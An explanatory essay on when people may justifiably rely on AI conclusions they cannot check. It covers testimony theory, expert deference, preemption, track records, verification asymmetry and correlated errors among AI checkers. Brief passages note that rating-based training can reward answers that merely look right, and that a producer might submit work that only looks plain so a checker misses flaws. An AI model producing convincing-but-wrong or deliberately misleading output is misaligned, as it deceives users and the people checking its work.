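# When humans should accept AI conclusions they cannot independently verify

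## What it means to accept a conclusion one cannot check

A doctor tells a patient with a hot, swollen toe that it is gout and prescribes a drug. The patient has never studied medicine but takes the drug anyway. Philosophers call this epistemic deference, which means believing something, or acting on it, because a source says so rather than because one has checked it. The doctor is an epistemic authority, a source much better placed than the patient to know what is wrong with the toe. Everyone defers in this way to pharmacists, mechanics, and the engineers who approved the bridge, usually without thinking about it.

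Suppose now that the patient types the same symptoms into an AI chatbot and gets the same answer the doctor gave. TechTarget's *90% of patients re-check AI chatbot health info with other sources* reports a survey of more than 2,000 patients by Merck Manuals, a publisher of medical reference works, in which 54% had entered a list of symptoms to get a diagnosis from AI. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) calls a chatbot used this way an epistemic AI system, one that serves mainly as a source of information and does work that people used to leave to experts. It is much less obvious that the patient has equally good grounds for believing the chatbot. The same difficulty arises wherever people rely on AI conclusions they cannot examine, such as computer code, mathematical proofs, and judgements that another AI system is safe.

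### Reasoning, outcome and source

The patient could check the reasoning by asking what made the doctor think of gout and whether those signs do indicate it. He could check the outcome by having a laboratory test fluid from the joint for urate crystals, or by seeing whether the drug works, though that is a weaker test because gout attacks tend to fade within a week or two anyway. Or he could check the source by looking at the doctor's licence, her years of practice, and how often her earlier diagnoses proved correct. The laboratory test is independent verification because it does not rely on the doctor who made the diagnosis. Asking her to explain her reasoning is less independent because the patient still depends on her to tell him what the signs mean.

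People who say they "check" may mean any of these. In the Merck survey, 90% of AI users said they take steps to verify what the chatbot tells them. TechTarget's *As patients rely on AI for medical advice, will bots replace care?* reports a survey of 1,000 adults by eHealth, an insurance marketplace, in which about two-thirds of AI users had acted on AI medical advice without confirming it with a doctor. Someone who checks a chatbot's advice about gout on Google but never calls a doctor could belong to both groups. Only 41% of the Merck users said they talk to a health professional.

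Many conclusions can be checked in one way but not in others. Nobody checks the reasoning behind a weather forecast line by line, because it comes from a simulation with far more steps than anyone could follow. Anyone can see the next day whether the forecast was right, but by then it is too late to decide whether to carry an umbrella. People can still check the forecaster, by looking at how accurate the past year's forecasts were.

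No later event will show whether a long mathematical proof is correct. A computer could test a claim about whole numbers on the first billion of them, and the next one could still be an exception. A mathematician's good reputation gives colleagues a reason to read the proof, but little more. However, the reasoning is written out, so anyone with the training and months to spare can check it, as can a program that tests each step.

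No later event will confirm the claim that a doctor may never lie to a patient for the patient's own good. It is also hard to establish an AI's track record here, because people disagree about which answers are correct. A reader can check each step of the argument for such a claim, but two careful readers may disagree about the first premise.

The claim that an AI system is safe seems harder to check than any of these. Nobody can read the system's internal workings in full. A system may go a year without accidents only because it hasn't encountered the situation in which it fails. An accident would settle the question, but that is the outcome everybody wanted to avoid. The source of the claim may be the company that sells the system, or another AI system whose reliability is just as uncertain.

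### Believing and acting

The patient can take the drug without believing the diagnosis. Let p be the probability that he has gout, B the benefit of the drug if he has it, and H the harm if he does not. Taking the drug is worthwhile when p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when p > H / (B + H). If the benefit is nine times the harm, he should take it at any probability above 10%, so he can sensibly act on a diagnosis he thinks is probably wrong. For an operation whose harm would be nineteen times its benefit, the threshold is 95%.

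How strong the evidence must be before someone acts on a conclusion depends on the stakes. An engineer may therefore spend an hour following up an AI system's report of a software bug, but refuse to let the same system, with the same confidence, set the doses on a hospital's drug pumps. Philosophers also disagree about belief, specifically whether an authority's conclusion should replace one's own reasons (which they call preemption) or count as one strong reason alongside them.

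### When nobody could check, and when nobody has the time

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it reaches its conclusions. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik 2019) adopts the usual starting point, the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, which says that a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the elements that matter to how it works. Opacity is therefore relative, and a doctor's reasoning is opaque to a patient but fairly clear to another doctor. *Grounds for trust* (2019) restates the definition in terms of justification, so that a system is opaque to a person who cannot access and survey all the steps of its justification. A trade secret prevents access, while a billion multiplications are too many for a person to survey even if they are published.

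Modern AI systems are hard even for their makers to understand. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) distinguishes training opacity, where experts cannot say how the training data produced the system's internal settings, from inference opacity, where they cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. A diagnostic model may have millions of these settings, and looking at them does not help a doctor understand the diagnosis.

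Humphreys also described essential opacity, where it is impossible for the person to know the relevant elements. Zednik points out that this impossibility is practical, because it depends on limited time, money and computing power. So the line between "no one could check this" and "no one has the time or skill to check this" shifts as tools improve, but it still matters which side a conclusion is on. A patient who lacks the skill to check a conclusion can pay for a second doctor. An organisation that lacks the time can thoroughly check a random one in fifty conclusions and learn something about the rest. If nobody could check even one, sampling doesn't help, and people can rely only on evidence about the source.

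### Why checking is often easier than producing

People can often check an answer they could not have found. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The P versus NP Problem* gives the example of a guest at a party who wonders whether she knows anybody there. On her own, she has to look around the whole room, but if the host says she must know Rose, by the dessert tray, she can check with a glance. Sudoku solutions and obscure facts on the web are also easier to check than to find. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) reports that on BrowseComp, a test of such web searches, the language model GLM-4.5 used about 75 tool calls (searches and similar operations) to find a candidate answer and 18 to check one.

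The mathematical version of the question, P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, but nobody has proved it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) overstates what is known when it invokes P versus NP and calls producing solutions "provably harder" than checking them for many problems.

In advanced mathematics, the evidence that AI systems can check their own work is encouraging but weaker than it first appears. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models write proofs and then judge their own steps, with human annotators supplying the correct verdicts. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. But a model could match the share it had written correctly just by approving every step. Beating that score shows only that each model rejected more incorrect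 steps than correct ones, which falls well short of reliable checking.

For some tasks, checking an answer is no easier than producing one, and may be harder. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that this can happen when a question has many correct answers, because the producer needs only one of them, while the checker must be able to judge any answer given, including borderline ones. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but no quick method is known for telling whether a given large number is the product of exactly two primes.

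Claims that something is absent, such as the claim that an AI system is safe, are also hard to check. Writing a program may be simple, but *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits* notes that showing it to be free of security flaws can take a full audit. A colleague can usually confirm a flaw that an engineer points out, but there is nothing comparable to point to when the engineer says the program has none.

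One reply is that a checker does not have to accept work in the form she receives it. She can return anything too tangled to follow and ask for a plainer version, and she can use other AI systems to look for flaws, since a flaw is easy to confirm once found. This works well when a plainer version exists and nobody is trying to deceive her. It works less well if the producer chooses work that only looks plain, and it is hard to know how often that happens because checkers cannot count the flaws they miss.

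### Track record and calibration

When people cannot inspect the reasoning behind a conclusion, they rely on its source instead, and they are often right to. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) argues more generally that people can trust a method without understanding how it works.

A track record is how often a source was right on questions whose answers people could later check. It is limited by its size and by the questions it covers. A source that errs 3% of the time will still give a hundred right answers in a row about once in twenty attempts (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so people can learn little about one-in-a-thousand disasters from a perfect run of a hundred. The second limit is more awkward because the record covers only checkable questions, and people usually consult it about a question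 they can't check. Using the record for that question assumes that the source does about as well on both kinds.

A source is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence come true 80% of the time. The stated confidence of such a source can serve as p in the inequality about the gout drug. But a well-calibrated source can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

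A good score can also mislead. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals by facial features. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure. Durán reads this as sorting about 95% of faces correctly, though strictly the measure is how often the system ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán concludes that nobody has grounds for believing that a person is a criminal because of his face, however well the network sorts pictures.

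Durán defines reliability as a tendency to be right across the cases that might arise, and he counts sound methods, competent experts and scrutiny by a scientific community as evidence for it, along with accuracy scores. The example may not separate reliability from accuracy scores as cleanly as he wants. Durán himself wonders whether the network would remain accurate on a larger and more varied set of faces. If it would not, testing it on such a set would have shown that it was unreliable, without any appeal to scientific standards.

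### What changes when the expert is a machine

Opacity alone does not distinguish AI systems from human experts. An interviewee in *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, a paper on diagnosing rare diseases, said that "many clinical experts are black boxes too". Hatherley and his co-authors agree that the explanations human experts give often do not match how they reached their judgements. Other differences between AI systems and human experts matter more for the patient and for anyone else in his position.

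One reason people cannot check AI output is its speed and volume. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. Code changes submitted for approval rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Reviews with a written human comment fell from about 39% of changes to 21%. A skilled reviewer could have checked any of these changes, but the company didn't have enough reviewer hours to check them all. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, although the researchers warn that this measure misses many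 defects. This was only one company, and it was unusually keen on AI, but developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also reported that AI-assisted code adds to the burden of review, which can lead to shallow or skipped checks.

Another difference is that an AI model can be copied. A patient who doubts one doctor can ask a second, who trained elsewhere and has different blind spots, but a patient who opens a new chat window gets the same model again. A thousand copies may agree because they share a mistake, a problem called correlated errors. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models as both solvers and checkers. They measured a checker's gain as the share of correct answers among those it accepts, minus the share among all the solver's answers. If a solver is right 60% of the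 time and 75% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own work and largest when the checker came from a different family of models. Stronger solvers were also more likely to accept a wrong answer that came from themselves or a closely related model. The models tested had at most 72 billion parameters and are well behind today's best, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over.

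Developers train chatbots partly by having people rate their answers. Raters who cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing one will reward both, so the training may favour answers that look right, whether or not they are. Doctors also learn what pleases patients, but they did not learn their whole manner of answering from millions of such ratings, and some of their patients come back no better, which shows them that the treatment failed.

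Theory can help determine how much any of this should worry the patient. Philosophical arguments and mathematical models can show what follows if a source is reliable, or if several sources share their errors, but not how reliable a given system is. Controlled experiments provide more direct evidence. Researchers give people AI advice on questions whose answers the researchers know, then count how often people accept the wrong advice. Applying the results to questions that nobody can answer still requires an inference. Case reports of AI-written proofs, or of AI systems assessing other AI systems, come from real work with real stakes, but people tend to write up the striking cases. Surveys and field data record how people rely on AI, and legal rules determine who must check and who is responsible for mistakes, but reliance that is common and lawful can still be unjustified.

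## Trust in testimony, human experts and machines

A patient cannot check his doctor's diagnosis or most of the other things he believes. He knows his own date of birth only because somebody told him. Philosophers call what other people tell us testimony, whether the speaker is a witness in court or a stranger giving directions. They have argued since the eighteenth century about what entitles a hearer to believe it.

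### Evidence first or trust first

David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that people believe witnesses because they have found that reports usually match the facts, and that they should be more doubtful when a witness stands to gain from the story. Philosophers call this view reductionism because it reduces trust in testimony to ordinary inference from evidence. Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), pointed out that children believe what people tell them long before they have checked anything. He thought people have matching natural dispositions to tell the truth and to believe what others say. In his view, people trust testimony by default and learn from experience when to doubt it.

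Both views have modern defenders. Elizabeth Fricker, in *Against Gullibility* (1994), argues that a hearer must watch each speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence, but need not show that testimony in general is reliable, which nobody could do alone. Tyler Burge, in *Content Preservation* (1993), holds that a person may accept any intelligible statement that a speaker presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons against it. Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), suspects that Burge and others rejected Hume's view too early. In his example, a small child hears an adult talk about the cat while both are looking at it, and may in this way collect decent evidence that people usually talk about things they are in a position to know.

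Burge's principle, taken literally, covers the chatbot too. But he justified it by arguing that an intelligible statement points to a rational mind behind it, and that rational minds tend towards the truth unless something interferes. Language models produce intelligible statements in a different way. Reid's version has a similar problem, because the patient is disposed to believe what the chatbot tells him, but whether it has a matching disposition to tell the truth depends on how the developer trained the model. The child's evidence was about people, so it doesn't show that chatbots are reliable.

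The disagreement matters less once the hearer knows something about the source. Goldman imagines a man sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The man may have some justification for believing the speaker, but he loses it when he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. Philosophers call such a discovery a defeater, meaning information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. Anyone who has heard that chatbots sometimes invent references has a mild defeater for whatever a chatbot tells him, so even a follower of Reid would want evidence about the chatbot.

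### Scientists who take each other's word

John Hardwig argued that experts, like patients, often have to trust what they cannot check. His main example in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or vouched for all of it. Koskinen (2023) explains in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that either only the group knows the result, or each member knows it even though trust in colleagues replaces much of the justification. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig added that this trust has to cover honesty as well as skill. A physicist who cannot redo a colleague's measurement would not notice if the colleague had made the number up.

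Goldman thinks Hardwig goes too far in describing such trust as blind. A layperson who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones. The patient can find out whether the doctor has a licence, even though he knows nothing about urate crystals.

Hardwig also set a limit, writing that the "chain of appeals to authority must end somewhere" (quoted in Duede, 2022, *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*). It has to end with somebody who has the necessary evidence. A patient, for example, trusts a doctor, who trusts a textbook, whose author trusted a clinical trial, and the people who ran the trial counted how many patients got better. If nobody can check an AI system's conclusion, it is hard to say who is at the end of the chain.

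### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field, does clearly better in it than most people, and can use that knowledge to answer new questions. He lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might have.

A layperson who listens to two experts argue can seldom judge the arguments themselves, because most of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only insiders can tell whether they are true. But if one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, the layperson can infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman also mentions quick, smooth replies as a sign of mastery, but a weak one, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

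A chatbot makes it easier to judge the argument itself, because it will explain a term repeatedly and restate a premise in words the patient can look up. But quick, smooth replies, which Goldman already thought a weak sign of expertise, become worthless as a sign, since a chatbot replies just as quickly and smoothly when it is wrong. Goldman cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, and developers who train models on users' ratings in effect reward it.

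The second kind of evidence is agreement among experts. Goldman worries about cases like that of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose the patient thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. If an expert is four times as likely to endorse such a claim when it is true as when it is false, her endorsement raises the odds to 4 to 1. If a second, equally reliable expert judges the claim independently and agrees, the odds rise to 16 to 1. If the second expert simply repeats the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, because she would have agreed whether or not the claim was true. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that agreement can add evidence even without independence. It might do so, for example, if the followers compared several gurus and picked this one for good reasons. But copies of an AI model made no such choice, so their agreement adds almost nothing,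 and even different models may share errors.

Third, other experts can appraise the expert. Goldman treats degrees and licences as a form of agreement, because the people who award them confirm that the candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. Examiners can test an AI system far more thoroughly than a medical student, even on ten thousand cases. However, an exam only samples what a candidate can do, and examiners infer the rest from long experience of people who pass. For example, a student who passes the pharmacology paper will almost certainly notice if a patient stops breathing. Nobody has such experience with a model released last month, and the developer may replace it next month. So even after a more thorough exam, examiners have weaker evidence about a model's untested abilities than about a doctor's.

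Evidence about interests and biases nearly disappears for a lone user when the source is an AI rather than a human expert, unless someone tests the model and publishes the results. A chatbot has no financial interests of its own, but its developer may earn more when users enjoy the answers and come back. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis in philosophy, treats inappropriate exclusions from the training data as the AI counterpart of an expert's bias. A patient can ask his doctor whether a drug company pays her, but he has no practical way to find out what a developer left out of a model's training data. Researchers can run tests on a model that would be impractical with a doctor. They can give it the same symptoms a thousand times, changing only what the patient says he hopes to hear, and count how often the diagnosis changes.

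The last kind is track record. Goldman notes that a layperson can sometimes check later what he couldn't check at the time. He can't follow an astronomer's calculations, for instance, but he can see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day. AI systems build up such records much faster than people do, so of the five kinds, this one seems to gain the most when the expert is an AI.

Duede doubts that a track record is enough, at least for deep learning, which trains the large neural networks behind most current AI. Researchers usually test a model on examples they held back from training, which shows how well it handles similar examples. But models with equally good test scores can behave very differently in use, and in many fields unusual cases are common enough to matter. Since researchers cannot directly see what a model has learned, they cannot tell which of several models with equally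 good scores will fail. This is a strong objection to relying on test scores alone, but a weaker one to relying on records from actual use. If a model has read a hospital's scans for five years and biopsies have confirmed its readings, the hospital has a good reason to rely on it for next week's scans. That reason may no longer hold if the hospital buys a new scanner.

### Testimony, instrument or something new

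Most accounts of testimony require a speaker who intends to communicate, and Bell assumes that current AI systems have no intentions. If he is right, the chatbot's sentence about gout is not strictly testimony. Freiman (2024) coined the term "AI-testimony" in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*. According to Bell, the term covers outputs that state or imply a claim, that no human had a direct part in producing, and that strike people much as human testimony does. Bell objects that this definition may exclude some outputs people can learn from. He gives the example of a student who puts an essay question to several models and hands in the best answer. The student had a part in producing the essay, but a professor who realizes a model wrote it could still learn something about Soviet media from it.

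Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but concludes that the justification must be of a new kind, different from those for relying on instruments or human experts. He divides instruments into two groups. Those in the first, such as Geiger counters and thermometers, work because a physical process links them to what they measure, and people can rely on them without understanding that process. Galileo, for example, kept improving his telescopes when nobody could explain refraction properly. Those in the second, such as computer simulations, work because their programmers know which equations they solve and why the method is sound. Duede argues that a trained neural network fits neither group, because no physical law ties its output to the world and nobody knows what principles it has learned. He thinks it doesn't fit the model of a human expert either,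 since other scientists can examine an expert's reasons.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Nico Formanek had already proposed a way to justify belief in opaque calculations, called computational reliabilism. They argue that a person may believe a simulation's result if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow the steps. They list four sources of evidence for reliability. Researchers can verify that the program carries out the intended calculation and validate its results against the world. They can also check whether the result survives changes in the model's assumptions, look at the history of similar methods, including the failures, and draw on the judgement of experts in the field. Much of this applies to AI, but verification does not apply well, because no programmer intended the calculation that a neural network ends up performing. The case for trusting AI therefore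 depends more on validation, which is possible only where somebody can find out the right answer.

Scholars disagree about whether an AI system can be an epistemic authority at all. Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that it can, observing that people already defer to sources that have no beliefs or do not testify. On Bell's reading, Hauswald counts as an authority anything that indicates the truth strongly enough for people to believe accordingly. Bell objects that a tree's rings would then be an authority on its age. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) apply a much stricter standard. They say that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack, but that a person who has properly mastered such a system forms a hybrid with it that can be both an expert and an authority.

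In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) rejects Hauswald's proposal, arguing that language models are "bullshit machines" and that an authority must be accountable, whereas nobody can hold a model accountable. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for talk produced without regard for truth. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* The question is fair, since a thermometer is usually right even though it has no regard for truth. Mizrahi's first argument seems to work only if indifference to truth makes a model unreliable, which people can test.

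His second argument is harder to dismiss, because others have reached similar conclusions from different starting points. Koskinen relies on a common distinction between trust, which can be betrayed, and reliance, which can only be disappointed. She says scientists accept an instrument they don't understand as long as some trustworthy person understands it and takes responsibility for it. Nobody can properly fill that role for an opaque AI system. Sparrow and colleagues (2025) go further in *The Testimony Gap*, claiming that a machine's outputs can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them.

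Bell would rather leave the definitions alone and reason about an AI system as if it were a human testifier. He proposes applying a conclusion about human testifiers to an AI system when three conditions hold: the system shares the relevant features with the human, those features explain why the conclusion holds for the human, and no known difference between the two stops the features from supporting the same conclusion for the system. For example, a good track record explains why one doctor is a better source than another, and AI systems have track records too.

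Bell's worked example is the philosopher Amber Ross's adaptation of Hardwig. One of Hardwig's conditions for deferring to an expert is that the laypeople have not done the reasoning themselves. Bell notes that if this were directly translated for AI to require that no person or transparent system has done the task, people could defer on questions they could easily have worked out. Ross's version avoids this by requiring that nobody has done the task at the scale the AI system will.

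Bell thinks agreement among sources carries over as well as track record does. This seems too quick, because the differences he lists don't include copying, which breaks the connection between agreement and truth. His argument depends mostly on his third condition, and applying it requires knowing a good deal about how the systems are built.

### Whether the label changes what anyone should do

Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that an AI can be both an instrument and an expert. Which word is right often makes no difference to the patient. Either way, he should want to know how often the chatbot is right about swollen toes and who paid for the study.

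The label does affect what the patient should do before he has such evidence. Burge would let him believe a stranger, but nobody would act on an unfamiliar gauge's reading without knowing whether the gauge works. The gauge is the safer comparison for an untested chatbot. The label also bears on whether an authority's conclusion should replace the patient's own reasons or, as in Lange's account of deference to AI, be added to them.

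The philosophers' positions differ most in practice over responsibility. Suppose two clinics use the same diagnostic system, with the same error rate. One passes the system's output straight to patients. In the other, a doctor signs each diagnosis without reading it. If Sparrow and colleagues are right, only patients of the second clinic could be justified in believing the diagnosis, assuming that a signature counts as accepting responsibility. The signature gives patients someone to sue, which is worth having, but it doesn't make any diagnosis more likely to be correct. It would improve the patients' evidence only if the fear of being sued made the doctor read each diagnosis before signing it.

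A better argument for responsibility is that the patient has to learn the machine's error rate from somebody. The company or research team that ran the tests could have left out the bad results. Even someone who relies on the machine as an instrument is taking people's word for its accuracy, and Hume's question about what the witness stands to gain applies fully to those people.

Hardwig's requirement about where the chain of authority ends can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the chain must end with a person who holds the evidence for that very conclusion, so nobody is justified in believing a result that no person can check. On the second, it may end with people who have tested the source, so some of these beliefs can be justified. Medicine suggests the second reading, since doctors were right to prescribe aspirin before anyone could explain how it worked. But those doctors had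 seen their patients' pain ease. When one AI system judges that another is safe, people may have no comparable evidence to observe, and calling the first system an authority does not provide any.

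## Whether an authority's conclusion should replace one's own reasons

Suppose a patient has good evidence that his doctor knows far more about swollen toes than he does. She says he has gout, but he had thought, with some reason, that he sprained the toe playing football on Sunday. He could set his own reasons aside and believe her, as preemption requires, or he could treat her word as one strong reason and weigh it with his own, as defenders of the total evidence view recommend.

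### From commands to beliefs

The idea of preemption comes from the philosophy of law. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz asked how it could be rational to do something just because somebody in authority ordered it. He answered that a legitimate authority helps people act on reasons they already have. His normal justification thesis holds that a person should normally accept someone's authority if he would act on his own reasons better by following her orders than by deciding for himself. Her order then preempts his reasons, meaning that it takes their place. Two business partners who bring a quarrel to an arbitrator gain nothing if each then weighs her ruling against his original arguments.

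Linda Zagzebski extended this account to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Under her preemption thesis, which Baril quotes in a review of the book, an authority's belief in any claim p gives me a reason to believe p too. That reason "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", so I should not weigh it together with them. The content of the belief makes no difference, so if the doctor had believed that the toe was infected, the patient would have had the same reason to believe that. He is justified in believing what she believes because he has carefully judged that he is more likely to reach the truth and avoid error that way than by trying to figure it out himself.

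On the view that an authority's conclusion should replace one's own reasons, a person can still remember those reasons but does not weigh them. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) rejects the view but explains this part of it with Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. The driver knows that he is late and that a ticket would be expensive, but if he accepts the law's authority, he stops without considering either.

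Zagzebski counts thermometers and satellite navigation systems as authorities too. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she explains that authority over belief does not depend on speech, because someone who knows better than I do has that knowledge before telling me anything. A chatbot could therefore be an authority in Zagzebski's sense even if its sentences are not testimony.

### The track-record argument

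Raz's main argument for preemption concerns a man who knows that an authority is right more often than he is. The man first makes up his own mind, then gives the authority's answer some extra weight where it differs from his. Sometimes this changes his mind. His error rate falls to the authority's in the cases where he switches, but stays as high as before where he keeps his own answer. Raz concludes that the man can match the authority only by following it every time.

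Zagzebski supports this with experiments, described by Lackey, in which rats and people predict whether a red or a green light will flash. If green comes up 75% of the time, rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People choose green on about 75% of the trials, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

Suppose an AI system and a user each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right 95% of the time and the user 70%. Their mistakes are independent, so the user is also right about 70% of the time on the questions the AI gets wrong.

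| | User right | User wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | 665 | 285 |
| AI wrong | 35 | 15 |

The user and the AI disagree on 320 of the 1,000 questions, and the AI is right on 285 of those, or about 89%. If the user always accepts the AI's answer, she scores 95%. If she overrides it in a random half of the disagreements, she scores 82.5%. If she overrides it in every disagreement, she scores 70%, the same as she would without the AI.

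Overriding the AI does improve a user's accuracy when she has evidence that the AI lacked and that evidence makes her right in more than half of the disagreements where she uses it. Suppose she has such evidence in 40 of the 320 disagreements and is right in 30 of those 40. If she overrides only in those 40, she gains 30 correct answers and loses 10, which raises her score to 97%. She has to measure the proportion on disagreements alone. A user who is right on 60% of some class of questions may still lose accuracy by overriding there, because the AI may be right on 90% of the same class.

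Arnon Keren agrees with Zagzebski that authorities give people preemptive reasons, but he thinks this argument fails. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), he argues that she overlooks differences between authority over action and authority over belief. A shareholder must either sell or not sell, but someone unsure whether a claim is true can suspend judgement. If the user in the example suspends judgement whenever she and the AI disagree, she avoids 35 false beliefs and gives up 285 true ones. This is better for her only if avoiding a false belief matters to her more than about eight times as much as having a true one.

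Zagzebski replies that an authority can also suspend judgement, and that people should follow it when it does. This works for a doctor who admits that she can't tell, but not for a system that answers every question. Even a cautious authority also doesn't know that a particular user is about to disagree.

### Evidence the expert has already counted

In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann defend a limited version of preemption without relying on track records. They argue that an authority's belief gives a layperson reason to think that someone better qualified has already evaluated the layperson's evidence. The authority's belief is therefore an undercutting defeater, which is information that stops evidence from supporting a belief without showing that the belief is false. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives the example of a man who sees red widgets and then learns that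 a red lamp is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but he can no longer use their appearance as evidence of that, however red they look.

Grundmann thinks an expert's judgement does the same to a layperson's evidence. A pupil believes from everyday experience that two events either happen at the same time or don't. She then learns that Einstein denied this. He had the same everyday experience and presumably took it into account. If the pupil adds her own experience to his verdict, she counts that evidence twice. Her confidence then differs from his, even though she has good reason to think his is the better response to the evidence.

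Grundmann sets limits on this defence. The expert's judgement replaces the layperson's reasons only within the expert's field, and only if the layperson has no reason to think that the expert missed them. The defence also fails where the same evidence allows more than one rational answer. The patient does not have to believe a doctor who tells him that his toe doesn't hurt, because he has his own way of knowing. If the doctor never asked about Sunday's football, he may still take it into account.

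Lackey thinks preemption is unnecessary even where the expert's view should always prevail. The layperson could keep all his own reasons and give the expert's view enough weight to outweigh them every time. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, answers that this may determine what the layperson believes but not how confidently he believes it, because any reason with some weight will move his confidence at least slightly away from the expert's.

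Hexsel is right about that, but moving away is a mistake only if the expert has already counted the reason. In the example of the 1,000 questions, the user's opinion was informative and independent of the AI's. The AI was right on 97.8% of the questions where they agreed and on 89% of those where they disagreed. A user who weighs both opinions correctly will give the same answers as one who always follows the AI, but she will know which answers are less secure, and this can change what she does. Suppose the AI recommends an operation whose harm would be twelve times its benefit, so that going ahead is worthwhile only if the AI is more than about 92% likely to be right. A user who discards her own view will always put that probability at 95% and go ahead, while one who weighs her own view will go ahead only when she agrees with the AI.

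If the AI had already taken into account everything the user knows, it would be right 95% of the time whether or not she agreed. Researchers can therefore test part of this dispute by comparing, over enough questions with known answers, how accurate a system is when its users agree with it and when they don't. Experiments on combined human and AI judgement provide some relevant evidence.

### Understanding, grounds and bad authorities

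Christoph Jäger objects in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) to what he calls Zagzebski's "Hobbesian approach". He thinks it goes wrong especially when a person and an authority already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. For example, a student might work through a proof, see why a theorem is true, and then hear from her professor that he believes it too. According to the preemption thesis, she should now believe the theorem only because he does, and not because of the proof she understands.

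Preemptionists can reply that the student keeps the proof. Grundmann stresses that the replaced reasons don't vanish and that a person only has to stop relying on them when judging whether the claim is true. The student can still use the proof to understand the theorem or explain it. Zagzebski herself accepts that moral understanding cannot come from an authority's testimony. This reply explains how the student can still understand the theorem, but it is still strange that a sound proof gives her no extra reason to believe its conclusion.

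*Epistemic Deference to AI*, by Benjamin Lange, cites Katherine Dormandy among those who object that preemption detaches people from their own grounds for belief. Suppose the patient recognised the symptoms of gout before he saw the doctor because his father had it. If he now believes the diagnosis only on her word and then discovers that she forged her licence, he has nothing left to support it, even though his original reasons were good. Keren answers that the doctor has probably considered the same symptoms, so adding them to her verdict counts them twice. That seems right while she is credible, but once she isn't, the symptoms are his only evidence, and he will be better off if he kept track of them.

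As further support, Keren observes that people blame a layman who refuses to defer to scientists, but not one who defers without weighing the evidence himself. Dormandy accepts the observation but argues that people blame the first layman for keeping a belief that experts reject, whether or not he sets aside his own reasons.

Lackey's objections concern authorities who don't deserve the position. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may sincerely judge that the group's teachers are her best guide to the truth, because the group taught her how to judge. Preemption would then make her racist beliefs rational. Preemption also seems to leave people unable to reject an absurd instruction. Zagzebski's own example is a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. Zagzebski says the patient can stop treating the physician as an authority, because he trusts his belief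 about the pills more than his belief in the physician's expertise. Lackey replies that comparing the two beliefs is just weighing evidence.

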